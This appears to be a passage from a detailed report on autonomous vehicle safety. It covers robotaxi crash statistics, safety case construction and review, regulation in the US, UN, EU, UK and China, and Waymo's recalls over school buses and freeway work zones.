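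Jang also tested the method by hiding one city at a time and predicting its crashes from the other three. Assuming the same rate everywhere gave poor predictions, so a company cannot simply apply its average rate to a new city. But using the learned similarities between cities worked no better than treating the hidden city as a random draw from a group of cities with different rates. In Jang's simulations, the advantage of using the similarities showed up reliably only with about twelve cities.

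Waymo (2026) reports that in their first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than expected of human drivers. They had no serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only 1.2, so this is weak evidence that the cars have fewer of them. Injury crashes are at least 65% lower in all five cities, so a similar result in another warm American city is plausible. None of the five gets much snow, so these results are almost no help in predicting how the cars would perform in winter in Boston or Denver.

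### Operators that do not publish their mileage

US companies must report their crashes but not the miles they drive, and Waymo is the only one that publishes enough mileage data for a comparison. According to Reyes, Waymo was involved in 1,200 of the 1,434 automated vehicle crashes reported between June 2025 and July 2026. It may also have driven most of the miles, so the crash count alone doesn't show that Waymo is more dangerous than the others.

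Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had ten police-reportable crashes in the IIHS data. That would be more than twice the human rate if its cars drove 1 million miles, but a quarter of the human rate if they drove 10 million, so the crash count alone doesn't show whether they crash more often than human drivers. The same is true of Cruise, whose driverless cars had 41 such crashes before the company stopped operating them in 2023.

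A year without a serious crash would not be enough to show that Tesla's automated vehicles have fewer such crashes than human drivers in Austin. Showing that would take almost 18 million miles without one, and the 420 automated vehicles Tesla had registered in Texas would cover only about 15 million miles in a year even if they all drove 100 miles a day without a supervisor. Tesla owners drive far more miles with the company's supervised software, but those miles do not show how the car would do alone, because a driver who takes over in time prevents crashes that the software would have caused.

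Driverless trucks need their own benchmark because they are heavier than cars and drive mainly on freeways. A truck company that has driven a million miles without a death has shown only that its death rate is below 3 per million miles, which is more than 100 times the human rate on city streets.

Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report their monthly mileage in each place, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. They also want limits on how much companies may black out in their crash reports, because some descriptions are completely unreadable.

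A June 2025 change to the reporting rules removed many trivial incidents from the data but created a new distortion. According to Waymo, companies no longer have to report a crash without injuries if the damage is below $1,000, unless their car struck something or no other vehicle was involved. A light bump may now go unreported if another driver hits a robotaxi, but it must still be reported if the robotaxi hits the other car. The share of crashes in which the automated car hit someone else could therefore rise even if its driving had not changed.

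### Dangerous behaviour without a crash

Even complete crash data would omit some of the most important warnings. Suppose a fleet illegally passes stopped school buses 50 times a year, and a child is in the car's path on one in every 1,000 passes. The fleet then has a 95% chance of hitting no child that year, in which case its crash rate looks the same as if it had stopped every time.

For this reason, several of Waymo's known failures barely affect its statistics. The empty car that a flood swept away in San Antonio injured nobody, and San Antonio is not among the five cities in the comparison. The cars that entered closed freeway lanes endangered workers, but a crash count would include them only if they hit something. It would not include the Waymo that held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. To find such behaviour early, companies and regulators have to count violations and near misses directly,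 for each software version and each type of situation.

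## Writing the safety case and having it judged

A company about to release a driverless vehicle has hazard analyses, test results, simulation scores and perhaps road data. A safety case connects them to the conclusion that the vehicle is acceptably safe, so that someone outside the project can check each step. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a fact that readers can trust, such as a test result, and an argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim.

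Companies can easily leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. "The car stopped at all 200 staged road closures" is evidence, but it supports a claim about real closures only if the staged ones resemble them. The company has to state and defend this assumption in the safety case.

### A fragment about closed work zones

Suppose a robotaxi company wants to claim that its vehicle does not enter closed work zones, which Waymo's cars have done. The company first has to turn this claim into a rate it can test. Assume that the fleet's planned routes lead to 500 closures a day and that the company accepts at most one entry a year, or one in 182,500 closures.

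Researchers at the University of York developed goal structuring notation (GSN) in the 1990s to draw such arguments as a tree. Rectangles contain the claims, which GSN calls goals, and circles contain the evidence, which it calls solutions. Other shapes mark context, assumptions and the strategy for dividing a goal. A small diamond marks a goal that nobody has supported yet, so gaps are easy to see. The table lists the elements of the tree from top to bottom.

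| GSN element | Content |
|---|---|
| Main goal | The vehicle enters at most one in 182,500 closed work zones |
| Context | "Closed" means that cones, barriers, signs or a worker bar the lane to ordinary traffic |
| Context | The claim covers one software version on the streets and freeways of the approved map |
| Strategy | Argue over three layers, all of which must fail before the vehicle enters |
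| Goal for the data feed | The road authority's feed lists at least 19 in 20 closures, and the vehicle takes another route |
| Solution | Staff found 2,000 closures on the road, and the feed lacked 80 of them |
| Goal for the driving software | It enters at most 1 in 1,000 of the closures it reaches |
| Solution | 3,000 staged closures without an entry |
| Goal for a separate lidar check | It stops the vehicle in at least 9 of 10 cases in which the driving software would enter |
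| Solution | 30 such cases, all stopped |
| Assumption | No layer fails more often because another has failed |

Multiplying the three failure rates gives 1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one entry in 200,000 closures, which is just within the limit. The company then has to look for reasons the argument could be wrong.

| Doubt | How the company could settle it |
|---|---|
| The closures missing from the feed are also the hardest to recognise | Test the driving software on unlisted closures only |
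| The 3,000 staged closures used only 40 different layouts | Count layouts as well as runs, and add new ones |
| Spray blinds the lidar that both the driving software and the check use | Repeat the tests in spray, or give the check its own sensor |
| Wind has blown the cones over, or a worker waves cars through | Define the right behaviour for each case |
| The released software differs from the version tested | Repeat the tests that the change could affect |
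| The vehicle stays out by stopping in a fast lane | Add a separate claim about where it stops |

The doubt about unlisted closures could invalidate the argument. Road authorities usually know about planned work in advance, but their feed may omit a crew repairing a burst pipe behind six cones. If the driving software enters 1 in 100 of these closures, the overall rate is 1 in 20,000, or about nine entries a year. Every solution in the first table would still be correct, but the assumption that connects them would be wrong.

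The fleet encounters about 25 unlisted closures a day, so a supervised fleet of the same size would need 120 days to encounter 3,000. In the meantime, the company could keep its driverless cars off freeways.

It is harder to show that a safety case covers the current software version when a supplier controls part of the system. Lee and colleagues point out that applications often depend on another company's AI model, which may change without notice. A robot maker that uses such a model would need a contract guaranteeing a fixed version, or its safety case could stop applying when the supplier changes the model.

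### The checklist in UL 4600

A safety case can argue well about one hazard and still be inadequate because it omits another. UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, is meant to make such omissions less likely. It was first published in 2020, and Philip Koopman was its main author. The standard requires a safety case and lists what the case must address, including interaction with people, machine learning, maintenance, data, testing, and the measurements that would show a claim has become false.

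The items have different weights. A company must address every mandatory item. It may leave out a required item only if the item cannot apply to its product, and a highly recommended one only if it gives a reason. Recommended items are optional. For the work-zone fragment, the maintenance and data topics point to possible problems that the tables omit, such as a technician mounting a lidar slightly askew or the road authority changing the format of its feed.

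Like AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 sets no minimum level of performance. A company can also treat its list as complete and stop thinking once it has filled in every entry. Koopman presents the items as "did you think of that?" prompts. An assessor can test whether a company used them this way by asking which hazards it found that are not on the list.

### The search for defeaters

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, which makes the search for doubts part of the method. A doubt that could overturn a claim or a step in the argument is called a defeater. The people writing the case must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) lists the five kinds of step that the method allows. Side claims, which state why a step is valid, give reviewers specific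 points to challenge.

| Step | Use in the work-zone fragment | Side claim |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion makes a claim specific | "Does not enter" becomes "at most one in 182,500" | One entry a year is acceptable |
| Substitution replaces a claim with a more useful one | Staged closures stand in for real ones | They are at least as hard to recognise |
| Decomposition divides a claim | One goal becomes three | The vehicle enters only if all three layers fail |
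| Calculation combines numbers | Multiply the three failure rates | The layers fail independently |
| Evidence incorporation connects a result to a claim | The test report supports the 1-in-1,000 rate | The tests used the release version |

The aim is "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement. This is realistic for the multiplication, but much less so for the claim that staged closures are as difficult as real ones, because a single photograph of an unusual closure could refute that claim.

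Assurance 2.0 also has no standard way to make sure a case covers everything. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at Wayve, propose a grid that divides development into requirements, testing and the period after release. Each phase has six factors borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This makes 18 boxes, which can be subdivided further. In the box for people after release, one question might be whether remote assistants can recognise a closed lane on video.

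People filling in a grid like this are likely to consider training and maintenance as well as software, but the grid cannot reveal a hazard that none of them thinks of. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that measuring confidence, handling leftover doubts and avoiding confirmation bias are still difficult in Assurance 2.0.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo described its general approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) and, in a 2025 paper, added guidelines for approving a software release. The company's target is the absence of unreasonable risk. It looks separately at hazards from the vehicle's design and equipment, from its driving behaviour and from its daily operation, such as a passenger opening a door into traffic.

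Waymo's staff compare each new software version with acceptance criteria in areas such as predicted crash risk, collision-avoidance tests, compliance with road rules and cybersecurity. They also consider problems that have emerged on the road. Reviewers estimate the remaining risk, and senior managers decide whether to approve the version for release.

Using several criteria keeps a good average from hiding a serious defect, but Waymo does not publish most of the limits it applies. Outsiders can see which criteria the company uses but not how bad a result must be to stop a release.

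Random variation in test results makes such decisions harder. If a safe release has a 5% chance of failing each of ten criteria, and the failures are independent, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. Managers who have seen many false alarms may begin to dismiss real failures. An assessor should therefore ask how often managers approved a release despite a failed criterion and what reasons they recorded.

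### The objection that authors look for confirmation

Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in a 2011 paper that safety cases encourage the wrong way of thinking. People whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is safe, and they will usually find some. She wants engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe, starting while they can still change the design. Chen and colleagues report a related problem with GSN, which companies sometimes use only to document decisions they have already made.

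The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 illustrates Leveson's objection. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its makers had finished a safety case for it about a year earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the makers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. A robotaxi company could make a similar mistake if it treated millions of safe miles as proof that a newly discovered hazard is harmless.

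Defenders of safety cases answer that independent assessors can correct this bias. That failed in the Nimrod case, where the independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the work without properly reading the reports. Independence helps only if assessors have time, expertise and access to the raw data, and if their next contract does not depend on a favourable answer.

A company can measure how thorough its reviewers are by planting faults in a copy of the safety case, such as an outdated test report. Suppose the reviewers find six of ten planted faults and 12 real ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the case contained about 20 real faults, and they missed about eight. The estimate will be too low if the planted faults are easier to spot.

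Another reply is to require the case itself to include counter-evidence, as Assurance 2.0 does. This is better than hoping that someone raises doubts, but authors may choose weak defeaters that they already know how to refute. It helps to give the task to a separate team that earns credit for finding flaws in the argument. Engineers can also use hazards they find with STPA, Leveson's method, as defeaters, so companies do not have to choose between STPA and a safety case.

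Measurements, which UL 4600 calls safety performance indicators, are harder to dismiss. The company sets a limit for each in advance, and exceeding it means that a claim may be false. In the work-zone fragment, the lidar check is expected to stop a car about once every 40 days. If the driving software fails at 1 in 100 unlisted closures, the check will intervene about every four days. Three interventions in 12 days would be strong evidence of a problem, because at the expected rate that many would occur in only about one in 280 such periods. On average, only 0.3 cars would have entered a work zone by then.

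Of the three replies, measurement depends least on the goodwill of the people who write the safety case. But it covers only what the company decided to count, and a limit loses its value if managers raise it each time the fleet exceeds it. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases", to remind their authors to look for risks.

### Zoox and Tesla

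Under US federal law, no independent assessor has to approve a car before sale. NHTSA sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply, and the agency can investigate afterwards. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and do not require a safety case. They also contain no performance requirements for an automated driving system that replaces the driver, as NHTSA confirmed in a ruling quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026).

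Zoox at first certified its robotaxi itself, although the vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. When NHTSA investigated, Zoox maintained in a letter that it had acted in good faith on a reasonable reading of the standards, but recognised that the agency considered hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors necessary. In August 2025, NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption on the condition that it remove or cover all statements that the vehicle met every standard. The agency then closed the investigation, according to its closing report.

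At the end of July 2026, Zoox received a second exemption, which allows commercial service. NHTSA (2026) exempted the vehicle from parts of eight standards, including those for brakes, rear visibility and windscreen wipers, until 31 July 2028. Zoox had to show that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met all the standards. According to Axios, this comparison was about things such as stopping distance, because NHTSA wrote that it had no authority to demand a higher level of safety in an exemption decision.

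The exemption's conditions do affect how the vehicle drives. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* reports that Zoox must keep trained remote assistants available at all times, disclose major software releases and send monthly reports on events such as lane departures and traffic citations. NHTSA can also order the whole fleet to stop if it finds an imminent danger.

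Tesla certified that the Cybercab met all applicable standards rather than asking for an exemption, and began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day into the technical data behind the certification. The agency is also examining how far Tesla relied on the view that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

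| | Zoox | Tesla Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for commercial service | Exemption from parts of eight standards | The maker's own certificate |
| Size limit | 5,000 vehicles over two years | None under self-certification |
| Weather | None that is adverse | Moderate rain, fog or snow, according to Tesla's guide for emergency services |
| Federal examination | Before the exemption | After certification |

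A week later, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions, according to Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala*. The most awkward issue is the brake standard, which requires a foot control. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls for certification and removed them later, which might violate the ban on disabling safety equipment.

Tesla replied by the 30 October deadline but asked the agency to keep its whole answer confidential. Only a 30-page guide for emergency services is public, according to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*. NHTSA has not said the Cybercab breaks any standard. The agency's earlier position on Zoox makes Tesla's reading look doubtful, but Tesla may have technical evidence that outsiders have not seen.

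Self-certification is the normal US procedure (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*), and NHTSA has already proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that only drive themselves. However, the agency says that existing standards apply until it has finished revising them (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification*). Even if the Cybercab meets every standard, as Tesla claims, this would not show that it drives safely.

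NHTSA now wants to develop standards for driving performance. Axios reports that the agency is working with technical experts from an SAE organisation and expects this to take about three years. US law requires such standards to be objective, so it is difficult to base one on an assessor's judgement of a safety case. NHTSA can deal with safety cases more easily in voluntary guidance. A paper it submitted to the UN working group in October 2026 lists "Safety Case" among its potential chapters, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

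Congress may go further for commercial vehicles such as lorries. The BUILD 250 Act, a draft law from May 2026, would require makers to build a safety case showing that the vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. The case would have to describe the ODD, the tests, the monitoring after release and how the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition. Baker Donelson notes that efforts in Congress appear to have stalled for now.

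### Approval by an authority

Other countries require an authority to approve a vehicle before sale. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted identical rules for automated driving under two agreements, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in the 1958 agreement must recognise each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for this.

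The version under the 1958 agreement is UN Regulation No. 185. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Press reports differ on when it takes effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month after the vote, while a UN official quoted in The Korea Herald expected January 2027. The later date fits the notice from the United Nations (2026), which gives countries six months to object to the draft the UN received on 28 July.

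Both sets of rules require a safety case. Makers must also have an audited safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor it after release.

Because the rules rely on a safety case instead of a single pass mark, the result depends on who assesses the case. Suppose one country's experts accept a weak argument about work zones that another country's experts would reject. Under mutual recognition, a maker could apply in the first country and sell the vehicle in both. The UN working party has drafted guidance on safety case structure and evidence so that authorities apply the rules consistently, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The guidance was on the agenda for the forum's November 2026 session.

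The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Authorities examine the maker's safety management and check whether its safety concept deals with the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks. They also assess whether simulation results are valid. The evidence a maker provides for these checks amounts to much of a safety case, even if the maker does not call it that. The rules originally covered only small series, which for passenger cars meant up to 1,500 vehicles of a type per year.

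Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 creates a system in which the government authorises vehicles as self-driving and a company takes responsibility for how they drive. The safety principles under the act must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. The act leaves the details of the evidence to later regulations. The Law Commissions' 2022 report, on which the act is based, recommended that companies submit a safety case, and the government's code of practice for trials already expects one. The government has aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

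China had finished drafting a mandatory national standard by June 2026 and was putting it through approval, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026). The standard sets minimum safety requirements for different levels of automation, introduces standardised test scenarios, and includes measures to inform and train users to keep them from relying too much on the system. China helped write the UN rules and supplied data from its own road tests, but the ministry's account of the national standard puts more emphasis on common scenarios.

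| Rules | Who judges first | Is a safety case required? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal standards | The maker | No | In force, under revision |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | National approval authority | Yes | Expected in force January 2027 |
| EU rules of 2022 | National approval authority | Much of its content | In force |
| British act of 2024 | The government | Depends on later regulations | Only partly in force |
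| Chinese standard | State authorities | Unclear from the ministry's summary | In approval in June 2026 |

### Learned safety components in EU machinery law

Makers of most industrial machines in the EU also assess their own products. From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require an outside body, called a notified body, to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. The same applies to such systems when they are built into a machine. The notified body can examine the design, approve the maker's quality system or check each unit.

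The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and lawyers and engineers disagree about whether the term includes a network that no longer changes after training. A narrow reading, which covers only systems that keep learning in use, fits the ordinary meaning of the words. It also fits the history of the text, because the European Commission's 2021 proposal covered AI safety software in general and the legislators then chose the narrower phrase.

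On a broad reading, training is the process by which the network's behaviour evolves, so the rule covers a network even if it is frozen afterwards. This reading fits the rule's purpose better, because the lawmakers were concerned that such systems depend on data and are hard to understand, and both are true of a frozen network. A rule limited to systems that learn in use would also cover very little, since hardly any manufacturer would let a protective device change its own behaviour in a customer's factory.

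| Product | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Safety camera that continues to learn in the factory | Covered | Covered |
| Safety camera with a frozen network | Not covered | Covered |
| Mobile robot with its own frozen person detector | Not covered | Covered for the detector |
| Laser scanner with hand-written rules | Not covered | Not covered |
| Learned route planner with no protective function | Not covered | Not covered |

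The dispute matters less for safety cameras than the table suggests. The regulation has a separate entry for devices that detect people, and their makers may assess them without a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. No such standard yet covers learned person detection, so the maker of a frozen safety camera would need a notified body on either reading. The mobile robot is a more difficult case because its maker does not sell the detector separately. Until the authorities or a court settle the meaning, that maker would be wise to involve a notified body early, because it may have to take the robot off the market if it guesses wrong.

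The answer originally also affected whether a learned safety component in a machine counted as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which it did if the machinery rules required an outside assessment. Its maker would then have had to meet two sets of requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight. The AI omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, removed this direct link for machinery. The Commission is instead to add requirements for high-risk AI through legal acts under the Machinery Regulation, much as EU law already handles AI in cars. Makers will then have one main set of rules. However, the omnibus did not define "self-evolving", so the dispute over frozen networks continues.

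## Keeping the safety case true after release

A safety case covers one software version in stated conditions, and both begin to change soon after release. Developers update the software, road crews set up new closures and the company expands into new cities. The company therefore has to watch for assumptions that no longer hold. When one fails, it must decide whether to restrict the ODD. It must also correct the fault and show that the correction worked. Two of Waymo's corrections in 2025 and 2026 did not end the behaviour they addressed, as further incidents on public roads showed.

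### Measurements that warn before a crash

Safety performance indicators test claims in the safety case against preset limits and can give a warning before a crash happens. The limits in these three examples are assumptions.

| Indicator | Claim it tests | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses that the cars pass, per 10,000 encountered | The cars wait until the bus has finished loading | 1 |
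| Wrong answers by remote assistants, per 1,000 that supervisors check | Remote advice does not lead the cars into danger | 2 |
| Stops by a warehouse truck's safety scanner, per 100 hours | The learned route planner does not make the scanner act more often | 5 |

Each indicator is a rate, so the company has to count encounters as well as failures. If it records no school-bus violations in July and ten in September, the reason may only be that school has started. NHTSA therefore asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

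A limit too close to the normal rate causes frequent false alarms. Suppose remote assistants normally give two wrong answers a week, and the company investigates any week with six or more. Chance alone will trigger an investigation about once every 60 weeks. If a confusing new screen raises the average to eight a week, the first week has an 81% chance of triggering an investigation.

### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

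Waymo's own monitoring detected its school-bus problem early. Unless otherwise noted, the dates up to December 2025 come from Waymo's recall report to NHTSA.

- 20 August 2025: Waymo produced a software release with a new method of predicting what other road users will do. It reached most of the fleet in mid-September.
- 22 September: Field monitoring picked up a car that drove on before a school bus had retracted its stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on the same date. A car stopped for a bus, then drove round the front of it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports.
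- 30 October: Engineers had traced a rising rate of such events to the new release, and Waymo decided to correct the software without waiting for the next regular update. It installed the correction between 5 and 17 November.
- 20 November: The Austin school district complained of five more violations since 5 November. It demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but the company refused, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.
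- 10 December: Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.
- Mid-January 2026: The Austin district's count reached 24 violations.
- 25 March: A Waymo car passed another Austin bus while children were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).
- 6 November: NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), which also reports six violations in Atlanta.

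Waymo had long designed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. After the August release, the software could wrongly calculate that a car waiting for a stopped school bus was blocking it, and the car would drive on. The correction ranked waiting for the bus above clearing its path.

The five violations in November are weak evidence against this correction, because Waymo was still installing it and some of the cars may have had the old software. In early December, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different makers for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations followed, and these are stronger evidence against the correction.

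At least one January violation had another cause. On 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms, then sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past. These preliminary findings come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's notice *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). According to School Bus Fleet, a Senate investigation has since raised wider concerns about remote assistance staff.

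The car had stopped correctly, so no change to its priorities would have prevented that mistake. Companies therefore need to count every violation, whatever its cause, and then sort the violations by cause. If Waymo had counted only violations with the cause it had corrected, its figures would have left out the January incident.

### Better than human drivers, and no citations since March

Human drivers pass school buses too, and five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. Waymo claimed that its November update made its cars better than human drivers in such situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman gives a rough estimate that the company's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

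The Austin figures allow a partial check. The district has cameras on all 519 of its buses and now records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or around 3,700 in the first five months of a school year. Waymo's 24 violations were about 0.65% of that five-month total. If Waymo's cars made up a smaller share than that of the traffic that met stopped buses, they did worse than the average driver. A share that small seems likely for a robotaxi fleet in a large city, but confirming it requires the encounter counts that NHTSA requested.

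Waymo replied to the recall query that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This does not contradict NHTSA, since most of the incidents could have happened between late November 2025 and March. At the earlier pace of about five a month, Austin's cameras would have recorded more than 20 violations between April and early November, even with the summer holidays. Recording none would be very unlikely without a real improvement.

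But a car can break the law without being cited, because a citation requires someone to record the car, report it and persuade the police to act. Koopman notes that the reports from Atlanta depended on observers who happened to see the violations. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents around its buses, which is reassuring only if the district had a way to detect incidents.

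### Freeway work zones

Waymo's recall report to NHTSA covers the freeway incidents up to June 2026. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes those in November.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | On six occasions, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how its cars respond to closures |
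| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, until it can find and correct the causes |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software and, from 25 June, begins to return to freeways |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame |
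| 6 November | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |

Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) puts Waymo's return to freeways in July. Waymo had added freeway rides in Austin by September, according to CBS News.

The May incidents happened because some cars failed to recognise the work zone and others gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The new software improved recognition, gave work zones more weight and slowed the car when it detected that it might be inside one. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one.

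California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) pointed out that the November incidents came after these corrections. Its spokesperson told KQED that the cars were an "imminent hazard to public safety" (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). Waymo replied that the US 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets. The order covers driverless operation and testing, but Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

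Waymo's documented entries are better counted by date than by car, because cars that meet the same badly recognised closure on the same night will tend to make the same mistake. There were thirteen entries before the correction and three after it. The first thirteen fell on three dates in the six months between the start of freeway service in November 2025 and the May pause, and the other three fell on one date in the four and a half months after service returned. If the correction had changed nothing, chance would still produce a later period at least this good more than a third of the time. The dates alone cannot show whether the correction helped, so the company needs to compare entries with the number of closures its cars met.

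The police incident happened during a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. One officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo. The DMV has asked for evidence that the cars can handle work zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. This condition is sensible because software that handled only the two reported situations correctly could still fail in a third.

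Experts largely agreed about the ban. Koopman welcomed it, calling it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco said automated vehicles remain safer than human drivers but often cannot understand context.

### When to restrict the ODD

Waymo restricted its cars within a day of the San Antonio flood and the Bay Area closures, but it kept them running during school-bus hours. Its recall report argued that a car passing a bus still had working sensors and collision avoidance. This is a fair point about children in view, but the law requires traffic to stop because a child may step out from behind the bus, where the sensors cannot detect her until it is too late.

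If Waymo had stopped for about eight hours on every school day, it would have lost many rides, and some of its passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who have more injury crashes per mile. As milder measures, Koopman mentions putting safety drivers in the cars or using school-bus tracking apps to keep the cars away from buses. He also asks whether people outside the company should take part in such decisions. One possible rule, agreed in advance, is to restrict driving in the affected conditions after the second event of the same kind and to lift the restriction only after a set number of encounters without a failure.

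Operating restrictions can fail. According to its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo applied weather and map limits to 3,791 vehicles after the San Antonio flood. These limits did not keep every car off flooded streets. An indicator of whether such a restriction is working might be the number of cars still on flood-prone roads when heavy rain begins.

A Waymo's collision with a child in Santa Monica shows how a car can be under the posted speed limit and still be going too fast for the situation. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a more detailed account than NHTSA's first notice, which described a double-parked SUV. The nine-year-old got out of a car queuing at a stop sign and ran between it and the SUV in front. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph under a 25 mph limit, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier.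 With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 17 mph and less than 4 from 10 mph. Waymo could count how often its cars pass queues outside schools at more than 10 mph, which would reveal the hazard even when no child runs out.

On 9 October 2026, NHTSA confirmed a review of Tesla's driverless cars, which also concerns speed. According to AutoSpies (2026), the agency received complaints that the cars exceed posted limits in school zones. The evidence is one report to the agency, three reports from social media and three video links, which is too little to estimate how often this happens. Tesla could measure how often from its own records by comparing each car's speed with the limit in force at the time.

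### How many clean encounters a fix needs

Suppose a fleet wrongly passed 1 stopped school bus in 1,000 before a correction, and the company claims the failure rate is now ten times lower. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 encounters without a failure. If one failure occurs, it needs about 47,000.

If the fleet meets 200 stopped buses each school day, 30,000 encounters take 150 school days, which is most of a school year. After 15 days without a failure, the company could claim that the failure rate is lower than the old 1 in 1,000, but it would need much longer to support a claim that it has fixed the problem.

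A correction that achieves exactly the promised improvement will probably fail this test.

| True failure rate after the correction | Chance of 30,000 encounters without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% |

To have a good chance of passing, engineers must therefore aim for a much larger improvement than they intend to claim. They must also state the number of encounters before they start. Otherwise they may stop counting at a favourable moment, or dismiss an early failure as a special case and restart the count.

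### Replayed logs, staged buses and simulation

Using driverless cars to collect all these encounters would expose children to the fault that the company is trying to rule out. It is safer to use recorded drives. Engineers can run the new software on every past encounter with a stopped bus and check whether it would have waited. This works unusually well when the original car waited correctly, because the new software should also wait and the recorded view stays accurate. When the original car drove off, its cameras moved away from the bus, so engineers can only check whether the new software would have started to move.

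Tests with staged buses use the car's real sensors and brakes but produce few encounters. If Waymo's two cars in the Austin car park had each approached a bus every two minutes for four hours, they would have made 240 runs. Even with no failures, those runs would only support a failure rate below 1 in 80, and only for those seven buses in that place. Sessions like this are more useful for recording how different buses look. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports Waymo's statement that it had collected data with the district on various light patterns and conditions.

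Engineers can simulate 30,000 encounters with a school bus in a day, varying the glare, the position of the stop arm and the children's movements. But if every simulated bus has brighter lights than a real one, all 30,000 encounters contain the same error, so engineers should first check the simulator against the staged runs.

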